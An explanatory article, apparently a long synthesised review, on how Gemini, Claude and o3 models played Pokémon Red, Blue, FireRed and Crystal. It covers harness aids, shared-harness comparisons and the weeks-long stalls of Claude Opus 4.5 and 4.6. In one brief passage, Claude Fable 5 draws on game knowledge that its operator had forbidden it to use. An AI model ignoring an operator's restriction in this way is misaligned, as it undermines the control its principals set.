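Google's engineers noticed another pattern, "Agent Panic", when Gemini's Pokémon were low on health or had used up most of their power points, which limit how often a move can be used. Gemini's reasoning then repeatedly stated that it had to heal the team or leave the dungeon immediately, often with the move DIG or an Escape Rope. Its play became visibly worse during these stretches, and it sometimes stopped using the pathfinder altogether. This happened often enough that people in the Twitch chat recognised it as it happened.

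The harness did not run the pathfinder automatically, so the main model had to remember to call it. When it forgot, it lost its best navigation aid just when it most needed a way out.

The label "panic" describes Gemini's behaviour. Language models are trained on many stories in which people in danger write and speak urgently, and they can produce similar text in similar situations. The engineers put the word in quotation marks and wrote that the model came to "simulate" panic. They did not claim that Gemini felt anything, and nothing they observed shows that it did.

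Press coverage was less careful. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* kept the quotation marks, though it compared Gemini's trouble to a player's sweaty palms when the low-health alarm sounds. The headline of GamesRadar's *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was* described the model as "having a breakdown", but Gemini kept playing and finished the game, so it did not break down in any ordinary sense. The article also suggested that random button presses might win in less than 813 hours. Bradshaw had made the same claim about Claude and had to withdraw it.

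The finding is tentative even as a description of behaviour. The engineers noticed the correlation by watching, and did not count how often Gemini called the pathfinder with a healthy team and with a weak one. Teams are usually weak after a long and confusing stretch in a dungeon, so the confusion may have come first. The repeated reminders to heal could also have caused the problem by crowding everything else out of the model's recent text. Logs of the run could help separate these explanations, and a direct test would change only the team's health.

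### Long histories and short summaries

Google's engineers saw Gemini 2.5 Pro looping when its history grew long, though they called the observation anecdotal. It suggests that a run like this is not an ideal use of the model's capacity to take in more than a million tokens. The engineers inferred that finding a fact in a long text and making a new plan from one are different abilities, and that a model can be good at the first but not the second. They also thought the looping was closely related to the fixation on false goals.

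Programmers were noticing something similar. Simon Willison, a software developer, quoted a user of the Hacker News forum who wrote that coding agents "poison their own context" with distractions and dead ends. The user estimated that quality begins to fall at around 100,000 tokens for Gemini 2.5, and worked around this by regularly giving a summary to a fresh instance.

Zhang's harness did much the same. A short summary removes old actions that the model might copy, but if the summary includes the claim that Gemini needs the TEA, Gemini can no longer check where that claim came from. The engineers considered the problem unsolved and named it as one of their main research directions.

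### A trap that the harness created

Gemini was stuck for about four hours on the Cycling Road, a sloping route where the game constantly pushes the player south. Two tiles there are blocked on every side except the north. A person can get out by pressing the buttons quickly, but Zhang's harness put a delay between presses, so Gemini could not. After landing on one of these tiles, it tried walking, an Escape Rope and DIG, none of which works there. It escaped with FLY, a move that takes the player to any town already visited.

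Google's engineers were impressed because this situation cannot arise in the ordinary game, so the solution cannot have come from a walkthrough. Gemini was also lucky to have taught FLY to one of its Pokémon earlier, since otherwise it might have had no way out. It escaped this trap much more easily than it gave up on the TEA, probably because it understood its situation correctly. It knew that it could not move, and each failed attempt ruled out one of a few options. In the TEA episode, the failed attempts did not rule out its false premise.

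### Was it cheating?

Viewers accused Zhang of cheating, mostly because of the changes in the first run. He replied that his interventions improved Gemini's general decision-making and reasoning, and that apart from the Rocket Grunt he had never given instructions for a particular place. He added that Claude's harness had gone through similar refinements, but before its stream began rather than during it.

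That is a good defence against the charge of dishonesty, but a weaker one of how general the help was. The boulder helper was built for one type of puzzle, which Gemini was failing at the time, and a viewer who described the prompts reported advice as specific as using Surf when a long route crosses water. In a second run, Zhang tested the finished harness without further intervention, and Gemini won. But he had built the harness by watching Gemini fail at the same game, so the second run does not show how well Gemini would have handled obstacles he had not seen.

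Zhang asked people not to treat the stream as a benchmark, since Gemini and Claude had different tools and received different information. He wrote that he had started it partly because Claude's harness had "many shortcomings" and he wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had been so much more successful than Claude, he said he thought Gemini had the better framework.

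In April 2025 Logan Kilpatrick, who led the product side of Google's AI Studio, posted about Gemini's progress and pointed out that the next best model had only three badges, while noting that it used a different harness. Gemini was then nearly twice as far through the game as Claude, after about 68,000 steps compared with Claude's 215,000. Bradshaw examined both harnesses in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* to judge how meaningful these numbers were.

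Bradshaw found that the Claude and Gemini setups offered much the same kinds of aids, from marked-up screenshots to a critic. Gemini had more detailed labels and the text map, a considerable advantage because neither model was good at reading the screen. Bradshaw thought that Claude arguably had the better pathfinding tool, since it reliably walked to any valid tile that Claude named. The commenter who pointed out that Gemini's pathfinder could cross half a map disagreed strongly. Gemini was not allowed to use the tool to enter unexplored tiles, but in a maze it had already seen, it could probably do in one or two steps what took Claude all day. This speed also helped Gemini remember its plan, since an agent that spends a whole day in a maze has forgotten its plan by the time it gets out.

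The commenter's argument is convincing for a game in which the player often has to return to old places, and it suggests that the harness explains a good part of the gap. Bradshaw concluded that the runs could not show which model was better. He also complained more generally that with enough scaffolding (the harness and its aids), such a test hardly measures the model. In his view, a useful benchmark would require models to manage mostly by themselves, and he would not be impressed until they stopped needing tens of thousands of confused steps.

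One reader called this an attack on a straw man, since nobody had claimed that the stream was a rigorous test, and said that getting this far with a fairly light harness was an achievement whether or not the harness resembled Claude's. Another noted that conventional programs had beaten Pokémon long before, one of them in under two hours, and that the interesting thing was to see a system do it without being trained for it. By that standard the first run was a real result, but one that Gemini and Zhang achieved together.

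### Later wins with fewer aids

One commenter wanted the model to build its own harness, review its performance and correct its weaknesses. In April 2025, Bradshaw doubted that the models of the time could do this, because on the streams they did not seem to understand their own flaws. He acknowledged that nobody had prompted them to look for flaws.

After the criticism of his first harness, Zhang had Gemini finish Pokémon games with progressively weaker ones. Around March 2026 it beat Pokémon Blue with a harness that *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes as comparable to Claude's. This harness no longer included the minimap, or the pathfinder and boulder helper with their prepared prompts, and it no longer worked out in advance which tiles Gemini could walk on. Gemini could still write Python scripts to plan its routes, and the post leaves readers to judge how reasonable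 that exception was. The public record of this run is thin, since the post relies on notes on the Twitch stream.

The exception matters because a few lines of Python can run a breadth-first search exactly, while the 2025 pathfinder had to simulate each step of the search without running code. But a script can only search the map it receives. Without the minimap and tile data, Gemini had to work out for itself where the walls were and realise that it needed a script.

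## Three models tested on the same Pokémon harness

Claude and Gemini played their streams on different harnesses, so their results were not a fair comparison of the models. In April 2025, the anonymous developer who wrote *Research Notes*, a friend of Bradshaw's, tried a more even comparison by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on the same harness. Bradshaw edited and published his account. o3 was a new reasoning model, meaning OpenAI had trained it to think at length before answering.

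The developer started from Hershey's public code and let Claude play. When he saw a recurring mistake, he added an aid to the harness and watched again. He wanted to make up for weaknesses such as poor vision and missing long-term memory, but leave the reasoning and decisions to the model. He wasn't sure where to draw the line between the two, and asked his readers whether one of the aids was fair.

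### How equal the conditions were

All three models received essentially the same information, but in different formats. Claude got the game state as about seven separate pieces of text with a screenshot, as in Hershey's code. For Gemini, the developer joined the text into one string and put the screenshot after it, because Gemini did not reliably notice the image otherwise. o3 often overlooked information in tool call results, so the developer moved the text and screenshot into a separate message. These adjustments probably made the test fairer, because testing o3 with Claude's format would have mainly measured how well o3 coped with that format.

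The test was informal in other ways. The developer gave no number of runs per model and no table of milestones, and he kept changing the harness, so two runs of the same model could have had different aids. The episodes he described come from the opening of the game, between the player's bedroom and Viridian Forest, and he had not yet tried Mt. Moon. His judgments of what helped are one person's impressions from a few runs, but unlike viewers of the streams, he could watch three models struggle with the same aids.

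### What each addition changed

When the developer first switched on the navigation tool, Claude almost never used it, and used it badly when it did, because it could not tell which tile had which coordinates. He therefore wrote the coordinates onto the screenshot, as both streams already did. Claude then chose tiles better but still used the tool only now and then. The tool occasionally got Claude past a small obstacle, but the developer thought that otherwise it mainly made the game faster to watch.

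The coordinates made it possible to add a tool for labelling places permanently. After going through a door, a model could label the door's position, and the harness then included the label in the text and on the screenshot. Claude stopped forgetting that it had already seen the Pokémon Center, but the overall benefit was small. The developer had to instruct the models firmly to add a label after every door or staircase, because they did not recognise that these were worth recording. A wrong label, such as an "entrance" on bare ground, could distract a model for hundreds of steps, though this was rare and became less frequent with firmer instructions.

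He then put green boxes on the tiles the model had recently walked on. If the model went too long without reporting progress, blue boxes appeared on every tile it had ever visited, to encourage it to explore new areas. The boxes were a substitute for the memory a person forms of places they have walked through. They helped only slightly, because the models mostly went where they had already decided to go.

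The marks became more useful in Viridian Forest, a maze of trees, when he told Claude to use them for a "depth-first search". This method follows one path to its end, returns to the last junction with an untried branch, and takes that branch. It requires a record of visited tiles, which the blue boxes provided. Claude seemed to understand the term and made a credible attempt, but lost confidence and gave up very close to the exit. The earlier instructions had explained what the boxes meant, and the new one gave Claude a procedure for using them, which it had presumably read about many times in programming texts.

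The developer had hoped to do without the coloured tiles of the Claude stream but concluded that the models needed them. He used the same red and cyan and added maroon for other characters. Before he added the colours, the models spent much of their time trying to walk through walls and tables. They did this less often afterwards, but they still mistook open ground for a building and searched it for a door. They also tried to enter real buildings from every side, and telling them that doors are usually at the bottom helped a lot. Sometimes a model would circle a building for 200 steps, write that it had looked carefully and the door was at certain coordinates, and then walk straight in.

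He brought back the critic because of these loops. He could tell it which signs of common failures to look for and how to address the main model. He thought it helped on balance, though it sometimes passed on false beliefs.

The models' maps disappointed him most. He gave the models a notepad for drawing maps with typed characters, but the maps were often nonsense, with inconsistent coordinates and wrong directions. The models could not navigate by them, and he thought the notepad probably did more harm than good. Even when he replaced the screenshot with accurate wall data from the game's memory, almost no model could turn it into a usable map. Maps drawn by ordinary code worked better, but the models did not fully understand those either.

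Bradshaw announced the release of the code on 27 April 2025 in *Open Source LLM Pokémon Scaffold*, which lists several revisions. Words had replaced the coloured squares, so a blocked tile was now labelled "Impassable". Putting information directly where the model needed it seemed to work better than explaining a colour in a legend, and for some reason it helped to write "CHECK HERE" on every unexplored tile. The harness also drew its own map and wrote on each tile how many moves away it was, so the models no longer had to work out these numbers, which are the ones a breadth-first search produces. A later update replaced the drawing with a plain list of coordinates, which worked better still. Bradshaw guessed that this had to do with how models break text into tokens. A map drawn with characters depends on columns lining up, and a model that reads the text in chunks may not see the columns.

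Another new tool called a separate model instance to explore an area by depth-first search. The developer told this instance to talk to people and leave through exits, but did not tell it the main model's goal. This at least made it unlikely to adopt the main model's false idea of where the goal was. According to Bradshaw, all these changes together helped "somewhat", but the models still played badly.

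### What the three models could see

The game begins in the player's bedroom, where the staircase is in the back right corner. Claude, Gemini and usually o3 walked straight to the bed in the lower left or the plant in the lower right and stated confidently that the stairs were there. They then wandered the room for 50 to 70 steps, sometimes more, until they reached the real staircase more or less by accident. The developer saw only o3 go directly to the stairs, in one of several attempts.

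The models also mistook items on the ground for people, and almost anyone in a Pokémon Center for the nurse. When Claude mapped its surroundings while standing in tall grass in Viridian Forest, it drew solid forest, which suggested to the developer that it could barely see where it was going. Gemini saw only somewhat better, noticing Pokémon Centers and the red mats at building exits more consistently.

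Readers of the post suggested reasons for the models' trouble with images. One had found that an earlier OpenAI model missed obvious faults in screenshots of web pages. He guessed that companies trained these models mostly on photographs, at resolutions too low for screenshots to be readable. This would help explain why models could do well on vision tests but fail in a cartoon bedroom. Another reader, who had mostly tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on the remake FireRed, noticed that if he mentioned a feature such as the exit mat, without giving its position, the model often began to see it and use it. In those cases the model must have taken in the necessary detail from the picture but failed to pick it out.

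Better vision alone would not have fixed the models' navigation. Even with labelled grids and an explanation of the coordinate system, the developer found all three models hopeless at any route more complicated than a straight line. The reader using Gemini 2.5 Flash reported an even simpler failure. The model correctly placed itself at (8,2) and a character below it at (8,3), but wrote that it would therefore move up to (8,1) to talk to him.

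### Why o3's mistakes lasted longer

o3 produced some of the best play the developer had seen. It remembered the opening of the game correctly and in one run got to the point of choosing a starter Pokémon about as fast as possible. Then it misplaced the three balls that contain the starters, which lie on a table in Professor Oak's laboratory. It recorded them two tiles to the left of their real position and spent hundreds of steps in a narrow part of the room, talking to Oak and to the player's rival. It even picked up Charmander, a starter it did not want. In other runs it spent hundreds of steps convinced that the bed was a staircase, and 800 steps convinced that it had found a Pokémon Center where there was none.

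The developer blamed o3's good recall of the text in its context window. The harness resends the history at every step, including the model's own statements. Once o3 had written down a wrong position, it read that statement at the next step, acted on it, and repeated it in its new reasoning, so the history soon contained the same error many times. Each new screenshot contradicted the error, but o3 was bad at reading screenshots and relied on the text, even though the text came from its own misreading of the screen. A model with poorer recall might have looked at the screen afresh and made a different guess, which could have been right.

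Additional instructions did not fix this. The developer suspected that o3 might get stuck in an elaborate loop forever unless the harness deleted its whole context every 1,000 steps or so when it had not left a location. He mentioned this as a brute-force remedy and did not report trying it. Deleting the context would remove true statements along with false ones, so it makes sense only for an agent that is already stuck.

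Gemini also held on to mistakes in its history. Claude made the same kind of error but was noticeably better at stopping and declaring its earlier claims nonsense, which the developer thought might be its greatest advantage. He did not test why. Claude may have given less weight to old text, but poor recall cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude must still have had an earlier claim in view when it explicitly rejected it.

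This seems hard to reconcile with the stream, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet deliberately lost at least eight battles because it thought it had already passed Mt. Moon. The harness may account for part of the difference. In the developer's version, Claude had labels, a history and summaries but not the stream's elaborate note system, so there were fewer places where a false belief could persist. The developer considered memory a smaller problem than vision or judgement, provided the harness handled it well. A reader who knew the Claude stream pointed to a bias in its notes. Claude wrote note after note about its wrong ideas while it was failing, but only one note or none about the solution once it found it, so the share of false statements in its memory grew the longer it was stuck.

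### Doubting the right label, trusting the wrong sentence

All three models knew that the player first meets Professor Oak in the grass north of Pallet Town. But they often mistook his assistant in the laboratory for Oak and spent hundreds of steps trying to advance the scene, even after talking to the assistant more than once. The developer concluded that the models could not trust their knowledge of the game over the text in their context.

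They were more sceptical of the label naming their current location, although it was also in their context and always correct. They often reasoned that it was "clearly in error", and one speculated that it had been teleported four cities away. Only a stern warning that the label came directly from the game's memory and deserved absolute trust suppressed these doubts.

Together, the two findings suggest that models tended to rely on their own earlier interpretations over both their general knowledge and the data from the harness. Gemini's search for the TEA fits this pattern, except that the false statement came from training. The developer addressed this problem by giving the revised critic a ranking of sources: it should basically always trust data from the game's memory, mostly trust its knowledge from training, not trust labels that the models had made, and mostly distrust its own vision.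 The critic first summarised the situation using this ranking, then removed inconsistencies from the summary, and only then advised the main model.

### Which model was better, and what it cost

The developer would not rank Claude above Gemini because Claude's vision was so bad, but he was not convinced that Gemini was much better on the same harness. He suspected that Gemini had got further on its stream only because it could see a tree that Claude could not. Readers pointed out that Zhang's harness read such trees from the game's memory and labelled them, so the stream did not show whether Gemini could recognise them. One reader thought that Gemini sometimes identified the right tree in a screenshot, but gave another reason for its lead: Gemini had memorised the whole route through the game, while Claude did not know what to do after the third badge.

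The developer's post gives an average rate of about $30 for 2,000 steps, or $750 for 50,000 steps, but it also estimates that the 50,000 steps to get through Mt. Moon would cost $1,500. Differences between models may explain some of the gap, since o3's 800 steps at the imaginary Pokémon Center cost about $100, roughly eight times the average rate.

### Later comparisons on a shared harness

More formal tests of the same generation of models support part of this. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark covering several video games, had twelve models play Pokémon Red three times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a mean score of 83.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.9, a larger gap than the developer's impressions suggested. DeepSeek-R1, which reads only text, came second with 75.0. Adding a picture to the text did not change Gemini's score and raised that of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, only from 38.9 to 41.7. Extra structure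 did not help a small version of Meta's Llama, which scored zero whether it acted directly, reflected on its moves, planned ahead, or both reflected and planned.

*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) describes a more controlled version of what the developer did by eye, using a harness with parts that the researchers could switch on and off. Help with perception mattered in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, particularly for Gemini and OpenAI's o4-mini. Memory mattered more in the number puzzle 2048 and in Candy Crush, where it also made results less variable. These games are much shorter than Pokémon, so the tests provide little evidence about the effects of a false memory over thousands of steps.

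All three models from the April test are now several generations old. Zhang later raced two generations of Gemini in Pokémon Crystal on his own harness, as he described in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and finished the game, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had won four. Each model played only once, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

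The change is clearest in vision. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5's vision-only run of FireRed in June 2026, it said earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with helpful tools. A blogger tested the claim in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. He gave Fable 5 an enlarged screenshot, its own notes and the buttons, with no overlay or location label. The model won the first badge after 1,785 steps, and 2,000 steps cost $73.50. FireRed's sharper graphics probably don't explain much of this, because the reader who had tried the game with 2025 models found that they did only marginally better than in Red. The 2025 developer had told his critic model to mostly distrust what it saw, while the blogger told Fable 5 to trust the screen over its memory of the game whenever the two conflicted.

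Smaller models still relied on their notes without rechecking them. In one of the blogger's earlier runs, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" in its notes and treated this as true for more than 1,800 steps, until he abandoned the run. He then added a rule that notes are past guesses that must be retested, and Fable 5 played under that rule.

Fable 5 also used its knowledge of the game much more effectively than the 2025 models, although the blogger had forbidden it. It noted that it would have to collect a parcel for Professor Oak, 141 steps before the game mentioned one. When he put the same model on the same harness in Pokémon Crystal, it failed to cross Route 29, near the start, in 763 steps and three attempts. It correctly understood that the ledges there work in only one direction, and it recorded each gap it tried. The blogger concluded that its fluency in FireRed came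 from a detailed memory of that game and not from its vision. One failed route is limited evidence for such a general conclusion, since Route 29 may simply be harder to read from the screen. But a model that has memorised the way through a game relies much less on reading the screen, so the success in FireRed is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would manage on an unfamiliar map.

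## Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6: weeks at single obstacles

Claude Opus 4.5, which took over the Claude stream in late 2025, was the first Claude model to get past the Rocket Hideout and Erika's Gym. It then won all eight badges and reached Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles. On the way it spent weeks at single obstacles, the worst of which took 112,000 steps. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. Each model played one run, and most of the detail comes from a viewer who wrote about Opus 4.5 in December 2025 and, with Bradshaw, about both models in *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*.

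### What Opus 4.5 did better

The biggest change was that Opus 4.5 could recognise most of what was on the screen, which the models of early 2025 could not. It found doors easily and recognised gyms, shops and Pokémon Centers as soon as they came into view. It had no trouble with the table of starter Pokémon, which had taken o3 hundreds of steps, and it could pick out Erika, the fourth gym leader, from a group of characters.

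One reader suspected that Anthropic had trained the new model on more pictures of Pokémon, since nobody new to the game would recognise Erika from a few pixels. Another participant replied that the older models already knew about Erika from text, and that memorised pictures would not have helped them because they couldn't make out even things they knew well. The participant also doubted that Anthropic had trained Claude for the game, since the company had kept the harness limited after Google's and OpenAI's models won. Neither could check, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to a game Claude had never read about.

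Opus 4.5 also made better use of its notes than earlier Claude models, which wrote notes diligently but rarely reread them. Viewers used to guess whether Claude would look at its notes and which part it would read. The earlier models also seemed to recall nothing older than the last few messages, although the harness sent them much more. Opus 4.5 referred to events from the past quarter of an hour, and it could usually follow its own written directions to repeat a route it had worked out.

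Opus 4.5 also noticed sooner when it was repeating itself. It got through Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had spent 69 hours there in its third run, or roughly 17,000 steps at that run's early pace. In Vermilion City, Opus 4.5 circled the town a few times and then walked to the dock, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had needed days to find the ship.

The model still missed some basic facts about the game. It never learned that walking in front of a trainer starts a battle, and treated these fights as random. It also rarely pursued two goals at once, even when both were on the same route.

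### Erika's Gym and the Rocket Hideout

Opus 4.5 first got stuck for a long time at Erika's Gym, which it circled for four days and 8,000 steps. It knew that the way in involved the move Cut, so it tried to cut through the roof. The tree it had to cut stood in plain view. On one pass that a viewer recorded, Claude was looking for an open path and walked past the tree with no sign of noticing it. A few minutes later, after giving up on finding an open path, it saw the tree on its way back.

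Eventually Claude left to do the Rocket Hideout first, which the game allows. More than 13,000 steps later it returned to the gym and found the right tree almost immediately, probably because the harness had by then summarised its history many times and the assumption that there must be a way around the building was lost. Inside the gym, Claude needed a few more hours to notice the trees that block the way to Erika.

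Claude spent about 9,000 of those 13,000 steps at a single spot in the Hideout. Two arrow tiles pointing left lay next to the character, and the only way forward led over them. But Claude knew the elevator it was looking for was to the right, and thought it could see it there. It came to this spot dozens of times and seemed to notice the arrows fewer than five times. Gemini had gotten stuck in a similar way in the same building.

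Opus 4.5 had help in the Hideout that earlier Claude models had lacked. A commenter, Levine, quoted the developer's list of changes for this run. Hershey had marked arrow and teleport tiles as not navigable so that the navigation tool would not send the character over one by accident. He had also delayed the screenshot until the character stopped sliding, so Claude no longer had to interpret a picture taken mid-slide. The December viewer thought these changes made the Hideout easier, but still not easy. The marking may also have made this spot harder, because Claude needed to step on an arrow that now had the same label as an obstacle.

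### Inattention and wishful misidentification

The viewer described two kinds of error that persisted despite Claude's better vision. In one, Claude fails to notice things that lie outside the direction it expects to go, such as the arrows and the tree. The viewer compared this to inattentional blindness in people, best known from an experiment in which many volunteers watching a basketball video miss a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

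Another viewer saw the same bias in where Claude searched. Claude could spend days looking for an entrance 30 tiles to the right without ever walking more than 20 tiles that way. It could also leave one corner of a room unexplored because it was convinced the answer was elsewhere.

Claude's other error was seeing the object it wanted where there was none. After hours of searching for the Hideout's elevator, it announced that it had found the elevator, but it was looking at some tables. At the spot with the arrows, it mistook a grey wall for the elevator and tried to step onto green boxes as if they were arrow tiles, although it had no trouble telling boxes from arrows when it was further from its goal. Claude made these mistakes more often the closer it thought it was to what it wanted.

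*On Getting Unstuck*, a later commentary on the Claude runs, treats the confusion over the tables as understandable, since Claude could hardly tell them from an elevator door if it had never seen either. The game does draw the elevator oddly (one commenter called it a "weird rug thing"). But unfamiliarity can't explain the confusion over the grey wall, because Claude had already seen the real elevator by then.

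The viewer thought the model's attention mechanisms, which determine how much weight each piece of the input gets, screen out whatever seems irrelevant, so the parts making the decision effectively can't see it. This is a guess based on watching the model play. A simpler possibility is that Claude relies more on its text than on the picture. Its goals, notes and recent reasoning all mentioned an elevator to the right, and it then took a blurry shape on the right for an elevator. The developer who tested three models on one harness had seen o3 similarly trust its own text over the screen. Showing Claude the same screenshot without its goals and asking what was in it could separate the two explanations, but the viewers reported no such test.

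### Silph Co.: a key on the floor

Opus 4.5 had already spent about 20,000 steps in Silph Co., the office tower, when the December account appeared. It spent just over 50,000 steps there in total, compared with 29,000 in the whole run before it arrived.

To open the locked doors in the tower, the player needs the Card Key, which lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way part of one floor. More than any other Claude model, Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless. It often failed to see them, even though the harness attached a small text label saying that something was a character or an item. It rarely noticed the Card Key, and when it did, it often dismissed it as an unimportant character. It spent weeks rechecking the floors and sometimes walked right next to items without picking them up.

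Like the word "explored" in Claude 3.7's notes on the Trashed House, the belief about items excluded the correct answer from the search. Each trip through the tower could only confirm that the key was not in the places Claude was willing to look. The size of the building made things worse, since Claude had trouble keeping track of which floors it had checked. *On Getting Unstuck* names two common causes of being stuck, a wrong assumption treated as fact and a shortage of alternative ideas, and both applied in Silph Co. If Claude had listed the things it had not yet tried, picking up the items would have been near the top.

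Many viewers had given up hope by the time Claude picked up the key on another trip through the building, and nobody could explain why it did so then rather than earlier.

### The Safari Zone and the Cinnabar Mansion

After Silph Co., viewers expected the Safari Zone to stop Claude, but it took only about 8,000 steps. As in the tower, Claude ignored an important item on the ground, the Gold Teeth, which the player trades for Strength, even though it had mentioned the move before. Much later it realised it had to go back, and it found its way quickly by following its notes. Another viewer thought a chain of requirements like this would have stopped many earlier models for good.

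Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in the Cinnabar Mansion. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026), a blog post reviewing forecasts about AI, gives about the same number for Opus 4.7's entire winning run, although Opus 4.7 could do more in each step. Opus 4.5 could not connect the switches it pressed with the barriers that opened and closed, and it kept making mistakes about them and writing them down.

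Notes like those that had worked in the Safari Zone work particularly badly in the mansion. All its switches control the same setting, so the barriers have only two arrangements, and each press switches between them. A note that a corridor is blocked is true in one arrangement and false in the other. To be useful, the note has to say which arrangement it describes, and Claude has to know which one it is in now. If Claude loses track of a single press, for example because a summary leaves it out, all its correct notes become wrong until the next press. It would then see a barrier where its notes showed an opening, and might wrongly change an accurate note.

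The Safari Zone and the mansion help to explain the viewer's comparison of Claude to a person who cannot form new memories. Such a person can manage well with written reminders as long as the reminders are accurate and the world doesn't change. The Safari Zone stayed the same between visits, so directions Claude had written weeks earlier still worked. In the mansion, a reminder could become false a moment after Claude wrote it, and Claude had no memory of its own to check it against.

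One reader found the comparison underrated and thought the lack of long-term memory was one of the main reasons language models are more impressive than useful, just as people with severe amnesia can reason normally but are much harder to employ. Another reader thought Opus 4.5 was superb at programming as long as it kept its knowledge in text files that he read and made small corrections to. On the stream, Claude wrote the same kind of files, but nobody corrected them.

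### 78% of the run in four places

Opus 4.5 spent about 179,000 steps in four places: the gym (8,000), the arrows in the Hideout (9,000), Silph Co. (50,000) and the mansion (112,000). That was 78% of the roughly 230,000 steps it had taken when a viewer reported on its struggles in Victory Road in early 2026. The remaining 51,000 steps included the opening of the game, the Safari Zone and the first part of its stay in Victory Road.

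Some of the 179,000 steps were useful. The figures for the gym and the arrows cover only the time Claude was stuck, but those for Silph Co. and the mansion cover the whole visit, and any player has to explore these buildings and fight the trainers in them. Claude also eventually found the keys, so some of its searching must have helped, even if viewers could not see how.

### Persistence or luck

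The viewer who reported the 230,000 steps thought the main lesson of the run was that persistence works, since a person who played as badly as Claude would have given up long before the eighth badge. Viewers regularly declared the run doomed and called on the developer to step in, but Claude eventually found the answer each time. This viewer expected Claude to finish the game if it had unlimited time. The December account suggests that Claude's poor memory may have helped, because it could not remember enough of its failures to get bored.

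Others were less impressed by how it found the answers. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* compares Claude finding the key in the mansion to infinite monkeys finally typing Shakespeare. Another viewer wrote that in both Silph Co. and the mansion, Claude kept retrying the same mistaken ideas with minor variations until it found the solution by chance.

These views are compatible, since an agent that never stops will get many chances to be lucky. If Claude had a one-in-a-hundred chance of picking up the Card Key on each trip, it would have needed a hundred trips on average and would almost certainly have got the key eventually. It had to succeed only once, because it could not lose the key afterwards. Luck helps much less when an agent needs many correct moves in a row and one mistake can undo them. If each move had an even chance of being right, ten correct moves in a row would take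 about a thousand attempts on average, and twenty about a million.

Earlier models were just as persistent as Opus 4.5 but spent months at the Rocket Hideout and Erika's Gym without progress, so persistence alone cannot explain why Opus 4.5 got further. Opus 4.5 could see more, which gave it more chances to notice the right thing in the same number of laps. At Erika's Gym, it succeeded only after it had stopped trying and gone elsewhere.

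A reader of the December account thought Claude could use something like boredom. Claude would stand still for a long time, move one square up, think again and move one square down. The reader expected a bored person to walk as far as possible in every direction and try to interact with everything. In Silph Co., a player who did this would probably have picked up the key within hours.

### Opus 4.6 in Victory Road

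In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches that look like small circles. The player can't pull the boulders, so one pushed into the wrong corner is stuck until the puzzle resets. One viewer called these puzzles by far the hardest in the game for AI models. Opus 4.5 seemed unable to see the switches and pushed the boulders around blindly. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two weeks after Opus 4.5 reached Victory Road, and the stream restarted from the beginning without complaints from viewers.

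Opus 4.6 played much like Opus 4.5 at first, and viewers were not sure it was better until it reached Silph Co. and the mansion. It took about 30,000 steps to reach Victory Road, so it spent at most that many in the four places where Opus 4.5 spent 179,000. A viewer's day-by-day comparison found that Opus 4.6 saved about 50 days, 45 of them in Silph Co. and the mansion. With only one run of each model, some of the difference could be luck, particularly since luck played a large part in how Opus 4.5 got out. But Opus 4.6 was much faster in both buildings, which luck explains less easily than a single quick escape. It probably also gave up failing ideas sooner.

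Opus 4.6 solved the first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder to every tile it could reach. This is a sound method for an agent that can't see the switch, and much better than the repetition in Silph Co., because each failed position rules out one tile. But each later puzzle had more positions to check, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch at all. It remained in Victory Road for months.

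Observers disagree about why. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, Claude could not see the switch. A commenter who had followed the run said that, as they remembered it, Opus 4.6 and probably Opus 4.5 could see that one tile looked different from the others. The models considered several explanations for the difference but showed remarkably little interest in it. Opus 4.6 often took the tile for an item, and it tended to ignore items. When it established that the tile was not an item, it dismissed the tile as "floor decoration". Occasionally it said that the tile might be a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose.

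Opus 4.6 sometimes also thought of finding the right tile before moving any boulders, but then a ladder or something else distracted it, and it went back to bumping into walls in case they hid invisible doors. The commenter pointed out that children in the 1990s didn't know what the switches looked like either, but by that stage of the game they remembered what an item looked like and could tell that a switch was something else. The commenter therefore mainly blamed poor reasoning and strategy, made worse by a poor memory for images.

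The commenter's version is more convincing because it is based on specific things Opus 4.6 wrote, while the other account's main author admits to not having followed this run closely. It also fits how Opus 4.5 treated the Card Key. Still, the two descriptions may differ less than they seem to, because a model that sees a tile only as a vague difference in the floor can mention it and still lack the detail needed to recognize that it might matter. Opus 4.7, which had better vision, had no such trouble with the switches and finished the game in May 2026.

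Opus 4.6 once wrote a note describing what a switch looked like, and according to the commenter, the note helped it with the puzzles that followed. It then deleted the note while cleaning up its memory files. Anthropic had praised the same model for its few, well-organised files. Tidy notes are easier to reread, but an agent that tidies them has to judge which ones it will need again. Opus 4.6 could not remember how much searching had gone into this one, and the description of a floor tile probably looked as unimportant in the notes as the tile did on the screen.

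## How Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and the stream restarted the game. In May the model got through Victory Road and won the final battles. The run took 325 hours, almost two weeks of continuous play, according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, a running collection of Bradshaw's short posts. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives about 112,000 steps over several months, which is probably wrong, because the model had been out for less than two months when it won and viewers thought it had needed far fewer steps than its predecessors. The blog may have confused the total with the 112,000 steps that Opus 4.5 spent in the Cinnabar Mansion.

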